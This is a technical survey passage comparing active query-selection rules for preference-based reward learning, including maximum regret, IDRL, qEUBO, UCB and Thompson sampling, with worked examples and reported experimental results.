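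In the third task, a mobile robot drove through a building with 18 areas that the user wanted it to use or avoid. Each area and travel time had an unknown weight, for a total of 19. With maximum regret, nearly every trial reached the best path after five questions, though a few failures kept the mean error at about 0.05. With information gain, the median error reached zero at the eighth question, but the mean was still about 0.15. The estimated weights were equally inaccurate under both rules. Presumably, most areas didn't affect the best route between a given start and goal, so the robot could find that route without knowing their weights.

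These results fit the objection quite well. The rules tie with four weights, when there is little irrelevant detail to waste questions on, and maximum regret does better when more weights add more of that detail.

In the driving tasks, information gain chose from random paths and maximum regret chose from best paths, but Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain the best paths made no difference. In the building, information gain did very badly with random paths, so they gave both rules the same pool of 5 to 32 paths for each start and goal, and maximum regret still did better.

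Simulated people answered questions chosen by maximum regret correctly at least as often as those chosen by information gain, even though only information gain has a term for how reliably the person can answer. In Driver, the average probability of a correct answer was 0.94 with maximum regret and 0.84 with information gain. In Extended Driver it was 0.96 against 0.92, and in the building it was 0.99 under both rules.

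The likely reason is that when mistaking one path for the other would cause high regret, the two also tend to differ a lot in reward, which makes the choice easy under the logistic model. In the four-trajectory example, though, maximum regret selects A–B, which the person answers correctly 88% of the time, while information gain selects C–D, which the person answers correctly 98% of the time. In Driver, the questions from maximum regret also became harder at the fourth, eighth and tenth steps, when the remaining paths were similar. All of these answers came from simulated people, and Wilde and colleagues left a study with real users to future work.

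### What maximum regret needs

The rule depends on a planner, a program that can find the best path for any reward function. The mobile robot's planner always found the best path quickly. Driver's optimiser sometimes returned a poor path, so Wilde and colleagues compared each result with a table of stored paths and used a stored path if it scored better. A robot that has to learn each behaviour by trial and error would need a separate training run for every sampled reward function, which could take far longer than asking the questions.

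The rule also applies only to comparisons of complete trajectories, each of which must be the best under some sampled reward function. It doesn't work for comparisons of short clips or ratings of single moments, so it can't be used in much of deep reinforcement learning, where people usually judge clips of a second or two.

The size of the advantage is also in some doubt. Maximum regret did worse in Lindner and colleagues' Driver experiments than Wilde and colleagues had reported. Lindner and colleagues had changed the reward model and the regret formula, and Wilde and colleagues had not released their code, so the cause could not be found. The results in Extended Driver and the building come from the rule's inventors.

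### Information about which policy is better

Lindner and colleagues kept information gain but chose questions for what they reveal about the best behaviour rather than the whole reward function. In their example, a robot collects food for a person and has time for only four moves. It doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, which takes two questions. Learning the whole reward function would take four.

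One could formalise this as information about which policy is optimal. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against it. The program would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is far too many. It would also spend questions on choosing between policies that are almost equally good. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), works with the difference in return, where the return G(π) is the total reward that a policy π can expect to collect. It has three steps:

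1. Build a short list of policies that could be optimal. The program draws a reward function from the posterior, finds a good policy for it, and repeats this a few times (a method called Thompson sampling).
2. Find the two policies on the list whose difference in return is most uncertain, meaning the pair with the largest entropy H(G(π) − G(π′)). Call them π₁ and π₂.
3. Ask the question with the largest information gain about G(π₁) − G(π₂).

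If a Gaussian process models the reward, the difference in return between two policies has a normal distribution, whose entropy rises with its variance. In step 2, the program then picks the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance, and in step 3 it picks the question that will leave that variance smallest. It can calculate both variances exactly if it treats the person's answer as a noisy measurement of reward.

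A question can help decide which of the two policies is better without showing either of them. For example, it can ask for a rating of one moment or a comparison of two clips from elsewhere. Questions therefore don't have to use complete trajectories, but the program still has to find good policies for sampled reward functions.

In the four-trajectory example, the short list is A and B. Comparing A with B gives 0.47 bits about the difference between them, comparing A with C gives 0.03 bits, and comparing C with D gives none, so IDRL selects A–B, as maximum regret does.

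Lindner and colleagues first tested IDRL on grids of 100 squares with random walls and 20 objects of ten types, where the goal was to reach the most valuable object. With a limited number of questions, IDRL found better policies than choosing questions by their information gain about the reward, whether the questions were ratings or comparisons. Its estimate of the reward over the whole grid was usually less accurate, because few of its questions were about objects that the robot couldn't reach or had no reason to go to.

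In Driver it also learned the best policies, but its lead over ordinary information gain was small. Wilde and colleagues had found a tie in the same simulator, so Driver seems poorly suited to showing the benefits of these rules.

**A corridor.** The benefits were much larger in a task where a simulated robot has to move along a corridor of 13 cells and stop at a goal. The simulated person rated short clips, and the reward model had 39 features, three for each cell. Lindner and colleagues used two kinds of robot, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". This table gives the regret of the learned policy after 20 questions:

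| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, short list updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, updated twice | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. It spread the 20 questions over the whole corridor, including cells that the current policy never reached. IDRL began with clips near the starting position and moved further along as the policy improved. This requires an up-to-date short list, which explains why IDRL's regret rises when the updates are rare.

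The updates make IDRL slow. A full run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. With a single update, the time fell to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. The extra computing time makes sense when the person's time costs more than the computer's.

For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues used a neural network and estimated the uncertainty of its last layer. They tested this version of IDRL on eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,400 simulated comparisons of clips. Averaged over the tasks, it learned good policies faster than random questions or information gain, but results varied by task. It was clearly better for a hopping robot, about equal for a walking one, and worse than random questions for HalfCheetah, a running robot, even though this was the only task on which the researchers had tuned its settings.

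Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation depends on which clips are available to ask about. IDRL could also draw clips from its short-listed policies, which the other methods didn't have. In a separate test, removing this extra source usually made IDRL worse, but in one task it made it better. This version took about 80 hours per run on a graphics processor, compared with 20 for the other methods.

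### When the next task is different

Maximum regret and IDRL both concentrate on a particular task, and details that don't matter in that task may matter in the next one. Suppose A and B are no longer available in the four-trajectory example, and the robot has to choose between C and D. Before it asks any questions, it has a one-half chance of guessing wrong and losing 4 points, so its expected regret is 2.00.

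| Question asked | Expected regret, all four available | Expected regret, only C and D available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| A–B | 0.24 | 2.00 |
| C–D | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| A–C | 0.89 | 1.69 |

The C–D question, which looked wasted before, now removes nearly all of the regret, while A–B removes none. If the robot is equally likely to face either task, the expected regret starts at 1.50. Asking A–B lowers it to 1.12, and asking C–D lowers it to 0.54. Information gain selects C–D, the better question here, although it doesn't take the tasks into account.

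Maximum regret would also select C–D if the planner computed the best trajectories for the new task. The problem is that it plans for the wrong task, which can be fixed by telling the program where the robot will work. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may be a poor way to learn a reward for use elsewhere, and suggest a future version that looks for good policies across a range of environments.

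### Choosing what should match

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer specify which similarities between reward functions matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two reward functions agree in the relevant way, for example by having the same best trajectory or by ranking a given set of trajectories in the same order.

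Ideally, the program would ask the question that makes the learned reward agree most with the true one. It can't compute this because it doesn't know the true reward. Ellis and colleagues therefore draw two reward functions from the posterior and let one of them stand in for the truth. A good question leaves a posterior in which two random draws agree with each other:

score = Σ_answer P(answer) × E[ f(w, w′) | answer ]

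This formula seems to require new samples for every possible answer to every possible question. Bayes' rule removes the need for them, much as it did for information gain, and the score becomes

score = Σ_answer E[ P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(answer | w) ]

All of these averages are over the current posterior. The program draws one set of samples, computes f for each pair, and reuses those values for every question. If f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of w after the answer, the rule reduces to ordinary information gain.

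Changing f can change which question the program asks. In the four-trajectory example, let f be 1 if two reward functions have the same best trajectory and 0 otherwise. The score is 0.79 for A–B, 0.52 for A–C and 0.50 for C–D, so the program asks A–B. Now let f be the number of pairs, out of six, that both reward functions put in the same order. The score is 5.29 for A–B, 5.06 for A–C and 5.46 for C–D, so the program asks C–D. This happens because both coins affect the ranking equally and the person answers C–D more reliably.

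Ellis and colleagues tested three measures of agreement between reward functions. The log-likelihood measure is high when each reward function gives a high probability to the choices implied by the other. A projection measure turns the rewards of a fixed set of trajectories into probabilities and takes the distance between the two lists. The third, EPIC, is an existing distance between reward functions that ignores changes that can't affect the best policy. The first two need trajectories or questions that are representative of the environment where the robot will work. None of the three needs a planner, whereas maximum regret does, and Ellis and colleagues regard this as its main practical problem.

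Their experiments all involve learning a reward in one setting and using it in another:

- In a synthetic test, each trajectory had 15 features. In the second setting, ten of them were always close to 1 or −1 instead of varying smoothly.
- In a simulated feeding task, a robot had to learn where a patient wanted the spoon. The questions showed one type of robot arm, and the learned reward was for another.
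- In a text task, the program compared comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and then had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for things like emotional tone, readability and relevance.

The new rule beat information gain in all three, and Ellis and colleagues report an improvement of up to 85%. In the text task, however, the log-likelihood version eventually did better than the projection version even on the projection measure, so optimising a measure directly doesn't guarantee the best score on it. Ellis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be choosing one question at a time, or that some measures may suit some domains better than others.

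The new rule had an advantage in this comparison because it had examples from the second setting and information gain had none. The comparison is a fair test of whether such examples help, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of the formula. Simulated people answered all the questions, including those about Reddit comments, for which the researchers drew 50 sets of preferences at random. The researchers scored the methods by the three agreement measures and did not train robots on the learned rewards. They did not test maximum regret or IDRL.

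Ellis and colleagues show that choosing questions greedily is close to optimal if their objective is adaptively submodular, the strong form of diminishing returns that information gain lacks. But they don't show that any of their three measures has this property, so the result may not apply to them.

### Regret as a target when learning from demonstrations

A similar problem arises when an expert demonstrates a task and the program chooses where each demonstration starts. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) compares information about the reward with information about the regret of the robot's current policy.

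Bajgar and colleagues explain why choosing the demonstration that reveals most about the total regret doesn't work. Suppose the robot can take a safe action worth 0 or one of two others, one worth +50 and the other −100, but doesn't know which is which. A random choice between those two has an expected value of −25, so the robot takes the safe action. Its regret is then certain to be 50. A demonstration would score zero because it would reveal nothing new about the amount of regret, even though it would show the robot how to gain 50 points.

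Their solution is to ask about each alternative action separately. For a state s and an alternative action a, they define the immediate regret as

max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, chosen action)}

where Q* is the total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. In the example, each of the two risky actions has an immediate regret of either 50 or 0, so there is something to learn. To simplify the calculation, the program sorts each value into one of three classes: zero, small or large. It then asks for the demonstration with the highest information gain about these classes. A second version multiplies the immediate regret in each state by how often the policy visits that state.

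For the unweighted version, Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a reliable policy, meaning one whose regret is below a chosen amount with a chosen probability. The limit is extremely loose, at about nine trillion demonstrations for the settings of their 10-by-10 grid. It is useful because it shows that the program can't get stuck on an uninformative state while the policy is still unreliable. One earlier rule, which selects the state where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, did get stuck in a grid with a "jail" where all actions have the same effect. It selected the jail every time, so the program learned nothing useful from the demonstrations.

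In the 10-by-10 grid experiment, every square had its own random reward and the robot always started from one of two squares. The weighted version reached zero regret by the 50th demonstration and clearly beat information gain about the reward. The unweighted version did only about as well as information gain, so the improvement came from knowing which states the robot would visit.

In an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start on any square, information gain about the reward and information gain about regret performed similarly, both in learning the reward and in producing a good policy. With so many possible starts, few of the rewards are irrelevant to the robot's behaviour, so a program that tries to learn all of them wastes little effort.

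## Upper-confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

The rules so far account only for what the program has learned by the end, not for the quality of the options it shows along the way. Upper-confidence bounds (UCB) and Thompson sampling come from research on problems where that quality matters because people are already using the options the program picks.

### The dueling-bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler in front of a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). Normally it picks one option at a time and receives a noisy numerical reward. In a dueling bandit, it picks two and sees only which one wins.

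Novoseller (2021), in *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, measures how well the program does by its cumulative regret:

cumulative regret = Σ [P(x* beats x) − ½] + [P(x* beats x′) − ½]

The sum runs over all the questions, x* is the best option, and x and x′ are the two options in the question. An option as good as x* adds nothing, while one that always loses to x* adds ½. Other researchers add up the lost reward instead, which penalises very bad options more heavily. In the four-trajectory example, showing C and D loses five times as much reward as showing A and B (10 points against 2), but is only 2.5 times as bad by Novoseller's formula (0.95 against 0.38). Both measures count the loss from showing bad options, whereas the regret in the maximum-regret rule is the loss from acting on the wrong reward function.

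Because both options in a comparison count toward the loss, the program can stop losing reward only by comparing the best option with itself. This comparison provides no information, but the dueling-bandit problem permits it. A program that must always show two different options keeps losing reward. In the example, it would lose at least 2 points on every question, even after it had identified the better of A and B.

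The formula also assumes that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. If people answer according to the logistic model, the option with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, unless there is a tie for first place. When the answers come from a group, there may be no Condorcet winner, because a majority can prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P.

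Novoseller describes Sparring, a method that builds a dueling-bandit algorithm by running two ordinary bandit algorithms of any kind against each other. Each picks one of the two options to compare, and the one whose option wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. Most of the rules below instead choose both options from a single model of the reward.

### Optimism and beta

A UCB rule acts on an optimistic estimate of each option's reward. If m(x) is the estimated reward of x and σ(x) is the standard deviation of that estimate, the bounds are

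upper(x) = m(x) + β σ(x)

lower(x) = m(x) − β σ(x)

An ordinary bandit algorithm picks the option with the highest upper bound, which is the estimated reward plus β standard deviations. Suppose one option has an estimate of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 3 with a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, the upper bounds are 4.5 and 5, so the algorithm tries the second option. It either finds that this option is better, or lowers the option's estimate and uncertainty and goes back to the first.

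The parameter β controls how much the program explores. With β = 0, it always picks the option with the highest estimate and may never discover that another is better. With a very large β, it picks the option it knows least about. If the uncertainty has a normal distribution, the true reward lies below the upper bound 84% of the time for β = 1 and 98% of the time for β = 2. Theorists choose β so that all the bounds hold at once with high probability, but practitioners often just tune it.

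*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to choose which pairs of language-model responses to compare. It trains an ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model, and takes m(x) and σ(x) to be the mean and standard deviation of the networks' scores.

Comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of reward, so two networks could predict the same result for every comparison while one scores every response 10 points higher, and σ would include this difference as uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that keeps each network's scores centred near zero. A second penalty, which fades as training goes on, keeps each network close to its own random starting point so that the networks don't all become the same.

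### Choosing two options instead of one

The UCB rule could be applied to pairs in several ways. The most obvious is to pick the two options with the highest upper bounds. Both could plausibly be the best option, so the program shows few bad options and learns about the ones that might be best.

Other rules use bounds on the probability that one option beats the other. If s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, then

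highest plausible P(x beats y) = s(upper(x) − lower(y))

lowest plausible P(x beats y) = s(lower(x) − upper(y))

Melikidze and colleagues test three rules based on these bounds:

- InfoMax picks the pair with the widest gap between the two probabilities, which is the pair whose result is most uncertain. It doesn't matter whether the options are good.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest upper probability. This is the pair in which one option could beat the other by the most.
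- MaxMinLCB first finds each option's most dangerous opponent, the one against which its lowest plausible chance of winning is smallest. It picks the option that does best against its most dangerous opponent, and compares those two.

Only DeltaUCB is new. Melikidze and colleagues designed it to produce pairs of responses with a large difference in quality, not to find the best response, because they believed such pairs would make better training data for language models.

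Despite its name, InfoMax does not maximise information gain. Suppose two responses are almost word for word the same and are either both worth 5 or both worth −5. Each reward is very uncertain, and the bounds treat the two rewards as if they could vary separately. With β = 1, the bounds therefore allow either response to be better by 10 points, and InfoMax gives the pair nearly the highest possible score. But the rewards are equal, so the person will choose at random and the information gain is zero. The program could avoid this by computing the difference in reward within each network and then taking the standard deviation of those differences.

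A comparison of a response with itself has the same problem, and Melikidze and colleagues' version of the rule has to exclude it explicitly.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which IDRL uses to build its short list, explores through randomness instead of optimism. The program draws a reward function at random from the posterior and picks the option that is best under it. The probability of picking an option therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best. Thompson sampling needs no β because the program explores less as the posterior narrows.

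Double Thompson sampling draws two reward functions and compares the best option under one with the best option under the other. If both draws give the same option, the program repeats the second draw until it gives a different option. Melikidze and colleagues' version stops after a fixed number of attempts and picks the second option at random.

Their version also differs from standard Thompson sampling by drawing each response's reward uniformly between its lower and upper bounds, so β still matters. Novoseller explains that the original double Thompson sampling also required the first option to be one that seemed to perform relatively well and the second to be one the program was less certain about.

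Melikidze and colleagues also introduce a reversed form, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), which pairs the best option under the first draw with the worst under the second. Like DeltaUCB, it is meant to choose two options that differ greatly in quality.

Thompson sampling's main practical advantage is that it needs less computation. For a linear reward, a UCB rule has to search over all plausible weight vectors and all options together, while Thompson sampling draws one weight vector and finds the best option for it. Its theoretical guarantees are somewhat weaker. For ordinary bandits with d reward weights, the proven limit on cumulative regret after T rounds grows roughly as d√T for the best UCB methods and as d√d√T for Thompson sampling, which is a factor of two with four weights. These are worst-case limits, and both methods may do much better in practice.

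In simulated dueling bandits with linear rewards, Novoseller compared Dueling Posterior Sampling, her version of Thompson sampling, with two pairs of UCB algorithms, each pair joined by Sparring. Her method performed about as well as the UCB algorithms, averaged over 100 runs in each of 12 settings. She tuned the UCB algorithms separately for each setting but used the same hyperparameters for her own method throughout, so the comparison if anything favoured UCB.

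### The four trajectories with bounds

In the four-trajectory example, A and B each have an expected reward of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. C and D have an expected reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The upper bounds are therefore 4 + β for A and B, and 2β for C and D. These are the first questions that each rule selects, where "mixed" means A or B against C or D:

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 5 |
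|---|---|---|
| Two highest upper bounds | A–B | C–D |
| InfoMax | C–D | C–D |
| DeltaUCB | mixed | C–D |
| MaxMinLCB | A–B | mixed |
| Double Thompson sampling, drawn between the bounds | A–B | any pair |
| DRTS, drawn between the bounds | mixed | any pair |

The two-highest rule asks A–B as long as β is below 4. Above 4, the greater uncertainty about C and D outweighs their lower expected reward, and the rule asks C–D. But with β = 4 the upper bound for C is 8, although C can never be worth more than 2. With β = 1 the bounds match the true range of each reward exactly, so any higher β allows for impossible rewards, which a real program usually has no way to detect.

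Even a β below 4 can lead to a wasted question later. Suppose the program asks A–B and the person says "A". With β = 1, the two-highest rule asks A–B again, which is sensible because the first answer may have been a mistake. With β = 3, the upper bounds are 6.7 for A, 5.2 for B and 6 for C and D, so the program compares A with C or D. This wastes a question because neither C nor D can be the best.

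DeltaUCB asks about a mixed pair when β is below 4. With β = 1, A could beat C by up to 7 points, C could beat D by up to 4, and A could beat B by up to 2. The answer to a mixed question is too predictable for the program to learn much from it, and showing the pair loses 6 points of reward on average. Asking it makes sense only if the goal is to get an example of a clearly better and a clearly worse option.

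InfoMax selects C–D for every value of β. With β = 1, the gap between the highest and lowest plausible probabilities is 0.96 for C–D, 0.76 for A–B and 0.27 for A–C. Like information gain, InfoMax does not account for neither C nor D being a possible best option. With β = 3, all three gaps exceed 0.99, so InfoMax scores the three questions almost equally.

If double Thompson sampling draws from the true posterior instead of sampling between bounds, it chooses the pair A–B every time, because either A or B is best under each of the four reward functions. In that case, DRTS always chooses a mixed pair.

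### What the guarantees promise

Many bandit algorithms come with a proof that their cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of questions. The average regret per question then falls towards zero, and as Novoseller points out, such an algorithm must eventually find the best option. No algorithm can achieve this if there are infinitely many options and an answer about two of them reveals nothing about the rest.

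Gaits and room temperatures vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of them, but similar ones have similar rewards. Searching for the best one through comparisons is called preferential Bayesian optimisation. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, developed a UCB method for it, which works as follows:

1. Among all sufficiently smooth reward functions, find the one that makes the answers so far most probable.
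2. Keep every function that explains the answers almost as well. The size of the allowed difference plays the role of β.
3. Take the newest option from the last question. Find the option that could beat it by the most under any of the remaining functions.
4. Ask the person to compare these two, then return to step 1.

Like DeltaUCB, this method looks for a large optimistic difference, but it can't increase the difference by picking a bad opponent, because the opponent is already fixed. In the four-trajectory example, if the newest option is A, B could beat it by 2 points, while C and D would lose by at least 1 even in the best case, so the program asks the person to compare A and B. Because each question reuses the last option, the person only has to try one new gait or temperature each time, provided they remember the previous one. The method works directly with the difference between two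 rewards, so it avoids InfoMax's problem with near-duplicates.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward lost over T questions is at most a constant multiple of

√(β_T × γ_T × T)

Here β_T measures how much room step 2 leaves for other functions, and γ_T is the most information that T questions could provide about the reward function. The rule doesn't try to maximise information gain, but γ_T still appears because the program may have to explore for longer when there is more to learn about the function.

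For linear functions and a common class of very smooth functions, the limit grows roughly as T^(3/4). The average loss per question falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many questions. For similar methods that receive numerical rewards, the limit grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to a comparison containing less information than a number.

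These results concern the long run and guarantee little about a session of 20 questions. They also require that people answer according to the logistic model and that the true reward function be at least as smooth as the program assumes. The required smoothness is usually unknown, so Xu and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and doubling the allowed complexity whenever the model fits the answers poorly.

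The guarantee covers both options in every question. Each option serves as the opponent in the next question, so counting both roughly doubles the regret. An earlier UCB-style method, *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta and colleagues, 2023), lets the program choose the context of a question as well, such as the prompt that two responses answer. Its guarantee is weaker because, according to Xu and colleagues, it limits the regret of only one option in each pair. The method picks the other option at random, so the total regret grows in proportion to the number of questions. That is acceptable in the offline training phase for which the method was designed.

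A guarantee proved for a rule may not hold for a simplified version of it. Melikidze and colleagues note that double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB have proofs of low regret, and that InfoMax has a limit on the number of questions it needs to find the best option. But their own program uses an ensemble with a tuned β and never compares a response with itself. With a fixed set of responses and no ties, every question would include at least one response worse than the best, so the program would lose some reward each time.

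### The expected value of the better option

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, start from the recommendation that the program will make after its last question. Their rule scores a pair by the expected reward of whichever option is better:

score(x, x′) = E[max(r(x), r(x′))]

qEUBO stands for "expected utility of the best option", where q is the number of options in the question, which can be more than two. If the person never makes mistakes, the program can recommend the option they choose and expect a reward equal to the question's qEUBO score. Astudillo and colleagues prove that, in that case, the pair with the highest score is also the best possible final question. Computing the score is much easier than using the direct method, which must find the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question.

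In the four-trajectory example, A–B scores 5 because one of the two is always worth 5. A–C scores 4 because A always beats C, and C–D scores 2. The program therefore asks for a comparison of A and B.

People make mistakes, so the program can't always collect the full 5 points. For pairs and the logistic answer model used here, Astudillo and colleagues prove that mistakes lose the program at most 0.28 points compared with asking a perfect judge the best question. In the example, the loss is 0.24 points, which is the expected regret that remains after asking A–B.

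The rule does not account for mistakes, so the score of A–B is still 5 after the first answer. The program asks A–B again, as it would under maximum regret.

Like a UCB rule, the rule favors both high estimates and uncertainty, but it has no β to tune. If two options have the same expected reward and their rewards are normally distributed, the score equals that expected reward plus a bonus of about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards. This bonus is almost zero for two near-identical options, however uncertain their rewards are.

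The closest competitor to qEUBO was qEI, which adapts expected improvement, a popular rule for numerical rewards. qEI scores a pair by how much the better option is expected to exceed the best estimate so far, counting anything below that as zero. It therefore tends to leave out the current favourite once its value is well known, since the favourite can't improve on itself. That is reasonable with numerical rewards, but with comparisons the program needs to compare new options with the favourite to find out whether they are better. Astudillo and colleagues constructed a case where qEI never finds the best option, however many questions the program asks. They also proved that qEUBO finds the best option if the number of options is finite and some technical conditions hold.

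Astudillo and colleagues tested the rules on six simulated problems with four to seven adjustable parameters. Three were standard mathematical test functions. The other three used data on car cabs, sushi and an animation of fire. The fire data came from people's answers to 100 questions about which of two animations looked more like fire. Each rule chose 150 questions after an initial set of random ones, and the researchers measured the regret of the final recommendation. When each question compared two options, qEUBO did best on every problem except the car cab. Overall, qEI came second and a form of double Thompson sampling third.

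The comparison also included a rule that maximises information gain about which option is best. It did much worse than qEUBO and was the slowest, taking 13 to 25 seconds per question against 7 to 12 for qEUBO. Its poor results may be partly due to approximation, because the rule requires an integral that can't be computed exactly. The tests didn't include a UCB rule.

Xu and colleagues compared their UCB method with qEUBO on 30 randomly drawn reward functions with one or a few parameters. Over the whole session, qEUBO lost more than 2.5 times as much reward as the UCB method, but its final recommendation was slightly better. The UCB method recommends the option for which it has the strongest guarantee. When Xu and colleagues had it recommend the option with the highest estimated reward instead, it approached the best option faster than qEUBO.

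They also ran 30-question sessions on seven standard test functions. The UCB method's final recommendation had the lowest average regret on six, and qEUBO's had the lowest on the seventh. Some of these leads were tiny compared with the variation between runs. On one function, the UCB method's average was 1.83 and the next-best method's was 1.87, with standard deviations close to 1. The UCB method also took less than a tenth as much computing time as a Thompson-sampling method that scores options by how many others they are likely to beat. Computing those scores takes far more computation than a single draw from the posterior.

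### Where the questions go

*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a software toolbox for adjusting robots and exoskeletons to a person's preferences. Users can choose Thompson sampling to find the settings a person likes best, or information gain to learn how the person feels about the whole range of settings. Tucker and colleagues preferred Thompson sampling to a UCB rule for dueling bandits because slightly more of its questions are about options that already seem good.

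In simulation, Thompson sampling concentrated on settings with high rewards. Information gain spread its questions much more evenly, while avoiding the worst settings. It avoids these because the toolbox uses an upper-confidence bound here too, but only as a separate filter that removes any setting whose estimated reward plus a multiple of its uncertainty falls below a threshold.

Tucker and colleagues also tested adding other kinds of feedback to comparisons. A person could suggest an improvement, such as a longer step, or put a gait into an ordered category, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Each added kind of feedback improved learning under both Thompson sampling and information gain, with 50 simulations per condition. The results can't be used to tell which rule was better, because the tests of Thompson sampling used a function with six parameters and measured how good the learned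 best setting was, while the tests of information gain used three parameters and measured how well the program predicted the categories.

In one experiment that Novoseller reports, three exoskeleton users tried the Thompson-sampling version on gaits with different step lengths. The program increasingly chose gaits that they seemed to like, and found similar but not identical favourites for the three. A later version adjusted six features of the gait, including step height and the tilt of the pelvis. The original method would have been far too slow, because its computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. The later version considers only gaits along a line through the current favourite and gaits the person has already tried. Each person walked in 30 gaits and compared each one with the gait before it, for up to 29 comparisons. They could also suggest changes.

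## Why simulations disagree about the best rule

In Driver, information gain and maximum regret led to equally good drives. Maximum regret did far better in the building with 18 marked areas. But in Lindner and colleagues' version of Driver, it did worse than originally reported. Much of this disagreement comes from choices that have little to do with the rules, such as what the experimenters measured, which questions were available and how the simulated people answered.

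### What the experimenters measure

Each rule tends to do best on the measure it targets. Bajgar and colleagues built one rule for learning the reward and another for producing a good policy, and each matched or beat earlier methods at its intended task. When an experiment reports only one measure, the choice of measure therefore partly determines which rule does best.

To test how well each error carries over to new scenes, Wilde and colleagues drew 40 hidden weight vectors, made 200 estimates of each, and compared the errors in the original scene with the path errors in five new ones. The original path error was generally a good predictor, but the weight error was reliable only near zero. Estimates with an alignment above 0.98 gave the best drive in every scene, but below that the results varied widely. Ten questions rarely bring alignment above 0.98, so many experiments compare alignments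 in the range where they predict driving poorly.

Measures of behaviour also have a weakness, because they depend on the scenes used to compute them. In the building, they did not carry over to new routes. For real people, whose true weights are unknown, the appendix to *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* recommends a third measure, the probability of their held-out answers under the learned reward. This number means little by itself, but it can be used to compare methods.

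*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, the distance that Ellis and colleagues later used as one of their measures of agreement. EPIC compares two reward functions without training a policy, and a small distance between the learned and the true reward guarantees low regret. A simulation study could report it alongside the other measures with little extra computation.

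Judging rules by the quality of the behaviours they show during learning can also reverse a ranking. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) compares information gain with CMA-ES, a search method that draws new candidates around those ranked highest so far, and with a hybrid of the two. In simulations with 8, 16 and 32 features, all three learned the person's preferences, but only CMA-ES and the hybrid showed better behaviours as the session went on.

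### Tasks in which the reward hardly matters

Some tasks can't be used to tell good questions from bad ones because the machine behaves equally well whatever reward it learns. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found many such tasks among the standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from recorded behaviour and can't try anything new. They replaced every reward in the recordings with zero or the average reward. In one dataset of expert hopping, a policy trained on the true reward scored 572, and one trained on a constant reward scored 617.

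This happens because the training method copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. If every reward is zero, no action gets extra weight, so the program imitates everything in the recordings, which produces expert behaviour if an expert made them.

Out of 17 tasks, Shin and colleagues picked five in which a trivial reward clearly made the policy worse. They then compared random questions with two rules, disagreement and information gain, using two ways of representing uncertainty. The simulated people compared short clips and never made mistakes. In this table, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of random behaviour:

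| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78 | 94 | 89 | 88 | 61 |
| Medium maze | 72 | 86 | 71 | 53 | 44 |
| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 96 | 114 | 101 | 84 | 92 |
| Merging traffic | 110 | 89 | 92 | 86 | 84 |
| Kitchen robot | 80 | 105 | 159 | 49 | 65 |

Shin and colleagues write that ensemble disagreement did better than random questions in all five tasks, but in their own results random questions did better in merging traffic. Information gain with dropout did worse than random questions every time.

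Even these results depend on how the runs are averaged. Each is an average of three runs. When Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, ensemble disagreement's lead over random questions in the medium maze shrank from 15 points to less than one. In the kitchen, information gain had beaten disagreement by 159 to 105, but it lost by 103 to 139 under the new average.

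The best rule also depends on the method that trains the final policy. When Shin and colleagues switched to conservative Q-learning, another standard method, ensemble disagreement fell below random questions in both mazes, while information gain with the same ensemble rose to 100 in the small maze and 115 in the medium one.

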